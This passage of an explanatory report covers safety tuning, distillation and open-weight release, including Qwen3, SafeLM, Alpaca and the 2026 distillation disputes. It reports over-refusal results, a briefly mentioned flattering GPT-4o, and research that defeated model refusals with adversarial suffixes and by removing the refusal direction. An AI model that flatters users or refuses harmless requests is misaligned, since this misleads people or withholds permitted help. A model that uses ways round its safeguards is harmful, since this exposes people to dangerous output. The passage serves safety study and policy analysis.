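If the filter accepts half of the model's answers, the first term is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, whatever the training data. The second term is zero only when r equals p⁺, so training on the model's own accepted answers requires the least change, and training on another model's answers almost always requires more. This guarantee holds only for harmless prompts, because the note about refusing changes the model's answers to harmful prompts.

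The table shows results, as percentages, for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models. Unneeded refusals are refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts, and reasoning is the average score on four math and science tests.

| Model | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Unneeded refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, original | 68.4 | 5.2 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, own safety data | 40.4 | 6.4 | 44.0 |
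| Qwen3 1.7B, original | 52.7 | 1.2 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, own safety data | 28.7 | 2.0 | 64.4 |

The reductions in harmful answers came with a drop of about one point or less in reasoning scores. Training the 0.6-billion-parameter model instead to refuse without any reasoning made it refuse 83.6% of the harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues also tried STAR-1, a set of safety examples from a larger model. It lowered the smaller model's reasoning score to 41.7 but left the larger one's at 65.0, so training on another model's data does not always weaken reasoning. For the smaller model, the whole process took about a seventh as long as reinforcement learning with GRPO. But the larger model still gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of HarmBench's requests.

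### Correcting the student's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher supplies probabilities for each next token, so the student is corrected on the mistakes it makes. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used a copy of the student as the teacher and shifted its internal activity so that it refused everything. Because copying such a teacher completely would ruin a model, the researchers identified the 50 tokens whose probability the shift raised most consistently and trained the student to match the teacher on those tokens alone.

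The training needed only 100 harmful prompts and no ordinary data. Across seven safety tests, it lowered Qwen2.5 7B's average compliance with harmful requests from 4.6% to 1.5%, while the average score on five ability tests hardly changed (from 68.9 to 69.2). It did much less for Llama 3 8B, whose compliance went from 3.8% to 3.5% and whose ability score fell by half a point. These models already refused most harmful requests before the training. The main comparison also doesn't measure unneeded refusals, which are worth checking for when the teacher refuses everything.

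### Safety from the start of training

A more expensive approach is to build safety into the base model. SafeLM's developers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on web pages they had rewritten for safety. They rephrased moderately unsafe pages with more context and turned the worst into refusals or educational articles. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. Both models received the same safety tuning and were then trained for one pass on a set of grade-school math problems.

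Shang and colleagues also tried to pass SafeLM's safety on to SmolLM2, by training it on SafeLM's answers or by having SafeLM correct SmolLM2's own answers. The table shows average compliance with harmful requests on four tests and average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

| Model | Compliance before math training | Compliance after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
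| SmolLM2 | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, trained on SafeLM's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, with its own answers corrected by SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

The math training raised SmolLM2's compliance more than fivefold, although its ordinary safety tuning had looked adequate before then. SafeLM hardly changed, but it was a much weaker model, with an MMLU score of 26.6%, barely above chance. Correcting SmolLM2's own answers preserved most of the safety without lowering average ability, whereas training it on SafeLM's answers gave no lasting protection. Both versions were about equally safe before the math training, so a test at that point would not have shown the difference.

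The benefit was smaller for Llama 3 8B, a larger model from another family. After the math training, it complied with 11.9% of harmful requests if SafeLM had corrected its answers, compared with 16.7% after ordinary safety tuning. Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained teacher, and training another from scratch would be expensive. The advantage also disappeared when much of the later training data was harmful, so this method offers little protection against someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards.

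## Who may copy a model: release decisions, terms of use and disputes over distillation

Anyone who has a model's parameters, also called its weights, can train away its safeguards, so it matters who gets them. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues saw drawbacks in each of three options. If anyone can download a model, harmful uses are hard to limit without regulation. If only the few organizations that can afford to train such models may use them, most people have no access to the technology. A developer can also keep the weights and sell access through an API, as OpenAI did, which lets it restrict what customers do with the model, cut off those who abuse it and limit how much text they generate. But outsiders then learn less about how the model works, and one company sets the limits for everyone.

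Alpaca exposed another weakness of releasing a model only through an API. Even without access to the model's weights, customers can collect its answers and train their own model on them.

### Why Stanford published its data

Taori and colleagues knew that publishing their recipe would show people with bad intentions how easily they could make such a model. They hoped it would also prompt researchers to work on defenses, and judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risks. They argued that releasing the data, code and weights as well would add little danger, because the recipe was so simple, and would help researchers a lot by letting them run controlled comparisons on identical material. They published the data and code, and asked Meta for guidance on releasing the tuned weights.

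This argument works only once the recipe is public, so it can't justify publishing the recipe. Taori and colleagues made that decision on their own judgment of the benefits, without measurements of the harm. In their favor, most of the recipe was already known, since *Self-Instruct* had appeared three months earlier and Meta had just described LLaMA.

The public demo was a separate risk because it gave a chatbot to people who could not have trained one. The students worried that it would make spam, fraud and disinformation easier. They filtered and watermarked its output, partly to establish norms that other developers might follow. When they withdrew the demo, they cited hosting costs and inadequate filters, and said that it had mostly served its purpose.

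Stanford banned commercial use of Alpaca partly because the model lacked safety measures. LLaMA's license also prohibited commercial use, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI gives customers ownership of the text its models generate, so this clause restricts what people may do with text they own. But it binds only OpenAI's customers. Someone who downloaded Stanford's 52,000 examples might never have agreed to OpenAI's terms, in which case only Stanford's noncommercial license applied to them.

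### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

Meta had tried a compromise by giving LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them. In early March 2023, about a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Stanford published Alpaca's data some ten days later. Within days, the programmer Eric Wang released Alpaca-LoRA, code for tuning LLaMA on that data with a single consumer graphics card. Stanford was still waiting to hear from Meta about releasing the Alpaca weights, but by then anyone with such a card could make a close equivalent.

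In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread, given how few protections it had put in place, and asked how the company had assessed the risks. As an example, they said LLaMA had written a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT had refused to write.

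That comparison is between a finished product and a base model, which has not been trained to refuse anything. Meta could have released a version that refused, but Wang's code shows that anyone could have retrained it with little equipment. The senators' stronger point was that restricting who may download a model does little if one recipient can pass it on.

Meta responded by releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 for commercial use as well as research, with chat versions that it had tuned for safety. The license still prohibited using Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models. Meta lifted that restriction with Llama 3.1 in 2024 but required developers to put "Llama" in the name of any resulting model.

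### What open weights make possible

Independent safety research is probably the best argument for open weights, because many experiments require changing a model or looking inside it. König and colleagues, for example, had to weaken chat models' refusals. Nief and colleagues had to control how many parameters training adjusted, so they could not have used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are secret.

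Some of this research reveals faults in closed models too. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used Vicuna's weights to search automatically for strings of text that stop a model from refusing. The same strings worked, to varying degrees, on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had not seen. The researchers told the companies before publishing. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models and found that refusals depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. Removing the pattern stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

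Both findings can help people defeat safeguards as well as improve them. But a company that might otherwise have trusted a model's refusals can learn how fragile they are and add other protections, such as filters outside the model.

Open weights also make results repeatable. Anyone who kept a copy of LLaMA 7B can still run the same model that Stanford tuned to make Alpaca, but nobody can rerun Alpaca's comparison with text-davinci-003, because OpenAI shut that model down in January 2024.

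The other main argument is that controlling access to a model gives a company power over its users. It can raise its prices, withdraw the model or decide that a line of research breaks its rules. Customers who run a model themselves avoid this, and some of the strongest critics of Chinese open-weight models accept that there is demand for them. In a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses adopt these models because they are cheap, customizable and competitive with leading American systems. The report's first recommendation is to build an American alternative.

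### What a release cannot undo

Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, even if someone later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it if it proves faulty, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Alpaca was a weaker copy of a model that anyone could already rent from OpenAI, so releasing it added little to what a criminal could do. The House committees describe a different case from September 2026, in which an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They add that removing such a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Stanford's argument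 about added danger would not justify releasing a model when the developer of an equivalent closed model had held it back.

The committees also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source security testing tool from China with a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open models, but it doesn't show that the attacker would have failed without one.

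In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, argued on Twitter that Alpaca showed a wider problem: a company that sells wide access to a model gives competitors what they need to make a near copy without building their own tuning data. No one had yet tested whether a court would stop competitors from selling such copies, but he expected that if one did, the copies would circulate through file sharing instead. He concluded that keeping the weights secret would protect companies much less than they assumed.

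Yudkowsky was right about the tuning data, which Stanford had bought for a cent per example. "Near copy" was too strong in 2023, when models trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly picked up its style but little of its knowledge. It is more accurate for reasoning and programming in 2026, because student models can learn methods from a teacher model's worked solutions. That change led to the current dispute between American AI companies and their Chinese rivals.

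### Accusations from companies and agencies

OpenAI began complaining about distillation in early 2025. In a memo to Congress in February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models. Around the same time, Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

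The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China. On February 23, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic named seven companies and gave much larger numbers in its September threat intelligence report (2026).

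| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total |
| SenseTime | – | No total |

These figures are all minimums and add up to about 190 million exchanges in the September report, but the periods differ too much for a fair ranking. Alibaba's total is about five times the figure Anthropic gave the senators in June. That earlier figure could not include July, so either the campaign grew or Anthropic identified more of it later.

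The companies allegedly used Claude for nearly every kind of work that InstructGPT's labelers had done, and more. They collected its reasoning and answers for supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics, and Zhipu used it to write tasks and filter training data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

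Anthropic says that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved at least some of the responses for training. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, some of which exposed working passwords and surveillance data.

The US government took up the companies' complaints. In April, the White House accused China in a memo of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign, ASIS International reported. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the core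 of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

### How the accused companies and China responded

The companies have said little. None of the three accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. In 2025, DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in published exchanges with the reviewers of its *Nature* paper on R1. It said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contain AI-written text.

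The June article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of accused companies three months later.

China's commerce ministry replied to the US agencies a day after their warning. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and says that American companies have distilled many Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies on this pretext. Xinhua's fuller Chinese-language report, *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), adds that some American companies abuse their market position by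 putting broad regional restrictions in their user agreements, and that the warning gives those terms official support.

The ministry is right that Americans distill Chinese models. The Allen Institute openly trained Olmo 3 on answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models. But those developers had released the models under licenses that allow such use, and nobody needed a false account to obtain them. The American accusations are about permission and deception, which the ministry's defense of distillation doesn't address. Its objection to the regional restrictions is more relevant, because they kept Chinese companies from becoming ordinary customers, though even ordinary customers may not train competing models.

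### How much distillation explains

The number of exchanges a company collected does not measure how much its models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the agencies quantified distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

Experiments with open models suggest that these companies collected enough exchanges to make a difference, since s1 needed only 1,000 reasoning traces and DeepSeek's own student models 800,000 samples. Anthropic says its own research found substantial gains in programming, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the companies collected. But a company that took millions of Claude's answers would still have to train a capable base model. It would also need training environments for reinforcement learning, which Anthropic says Claude helped Alibaba develop.

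The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Those two models fall outside the period the agencies give and could have contributed only to later updates. The list is therefore poor evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1, though the dates do not disprove the broader charge.

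The agencies have a stronger case when they criticize DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, because it leaves out the cost of obtaining data. Alpaca's $600 figure was misleading in the same way.

Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports US controls on exporting advanced chips to China. It argues that China's progress does not show that the controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on American models and distilling at this scale also requires advanced chips. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents supports the claim that distillation is widespread. But Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) concludes that distillation could undercut the controls. Both views can be true, because distillation reduces the number of chips a developer needs but does not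 eliminate the need.

Anthropic's main safety argument is that copied models lose the protections of the original. This worry is reasonable for a student model trained mostly on programming and reasoning, although students of ChatGPT did pick up some of its refusals. Anthropic also found, more worryingly, that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about them, because general reasoning carries over. Filtering dangerous topics out of a model's answers would therefore not keep those abilities from a student.

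### Training on other people's work

The Decoder reported Google's and OpenAI's complaints of data theft with the comment "yes, you read that right". Both companies had trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing. American AI companies face several lawsuits from media organizations, artists and other creators who say the companies used their work without permission or payment.

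The companies' defense is that they learned from publicly available text, whereas the distillers broke an agreement and lied about who they were. But in 2025, a federal judge ruled that although Anthropic's training on books was fair use, building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle with authors. Those authors had also never agreed to have their work used in a product that might compete with them.

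The objection is a good reason not to call distillation "theft", and Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal. The objection is weaker against the safety argument. If a model can help people carry out serious cyberattacks, unrestricted copies are dangerous regardless of how the original developer acquired the training data.

### What terms, detection and laws can do

Terms of use let a company close accounts and perhaps sue for breach of contract. They bind only people who accepted them, and an American judgment is hard to enforce against a company with no assets in the United States. They still influence firms that care about their legal position, as when Databricks had its employees write Dolly's training data.

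Detection can stop some copying in progress. A single request for a well-reasoned data analysis looks harmless, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts. Judging accounts one at a time would produce too many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts are distilling, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the honest accounts. It flags 95 distillers and 999 honest customers, so over 90% of the flagged accounts are honest. Evidence that links accounts to one another, or to a known company, reduces these errors.

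Companies can also make their models' answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which removes much of what a student model would learn from but also prevents honest users from checking the full reasoning. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. A customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, and the altered responses could make a researcher's measurements wrong.

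Safety researchers are especially exposed to such mistakes because they too send thousands of similar prompts. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programs. These checks may be necessary, but they make closed models harder to study independently, which strengthens the case for open ones.

One company's defenses may also only drive distillers to other models. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from its Fable model, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model. For this reason, Anthropic and the agencies want companies to share what they detect. Even then, Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers purchases of other people's conversations much harder to stop than direct requests, because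 the buyer never contacts the company whose model wrote the answers.

Congress is considering several proposals. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in October 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The definition can't be based on the training method, since Stanford, the Allen Institute and Alibaba all trained student models on a teacher model's answers. A definition based on fraud would cover false accounts but not purchased conversations. One based on breach of contract would let companies define an attack through their own terms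 of use.

Pat Harrigan, one of the bill's sponsors, fears that China will stay 6 to 12 months behind at 5% to 10% of the cost, then overtake American companies once their funding falters. His cosponsor George Whitesides argues that every month of delay gives more time to build safeguards. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) makes a similar argument for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and for adding the accused companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. The value of delay depends on whether companies and governments use the time for safety, which is not guaranteed.

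As of mid-October, the US had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons, yet it collected more than 3 million exchanges with Claude in 17 days and released the most cyber-capable open-weight model NIST had seen. A listing therefore does not by itself prevent distillation or the release of a powerful model.

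Restrictions on computing may have more effect, because a student model still has to be trained somewhere. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American technology in November. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would delay the next Kimi models but would not affect those already downloaded.
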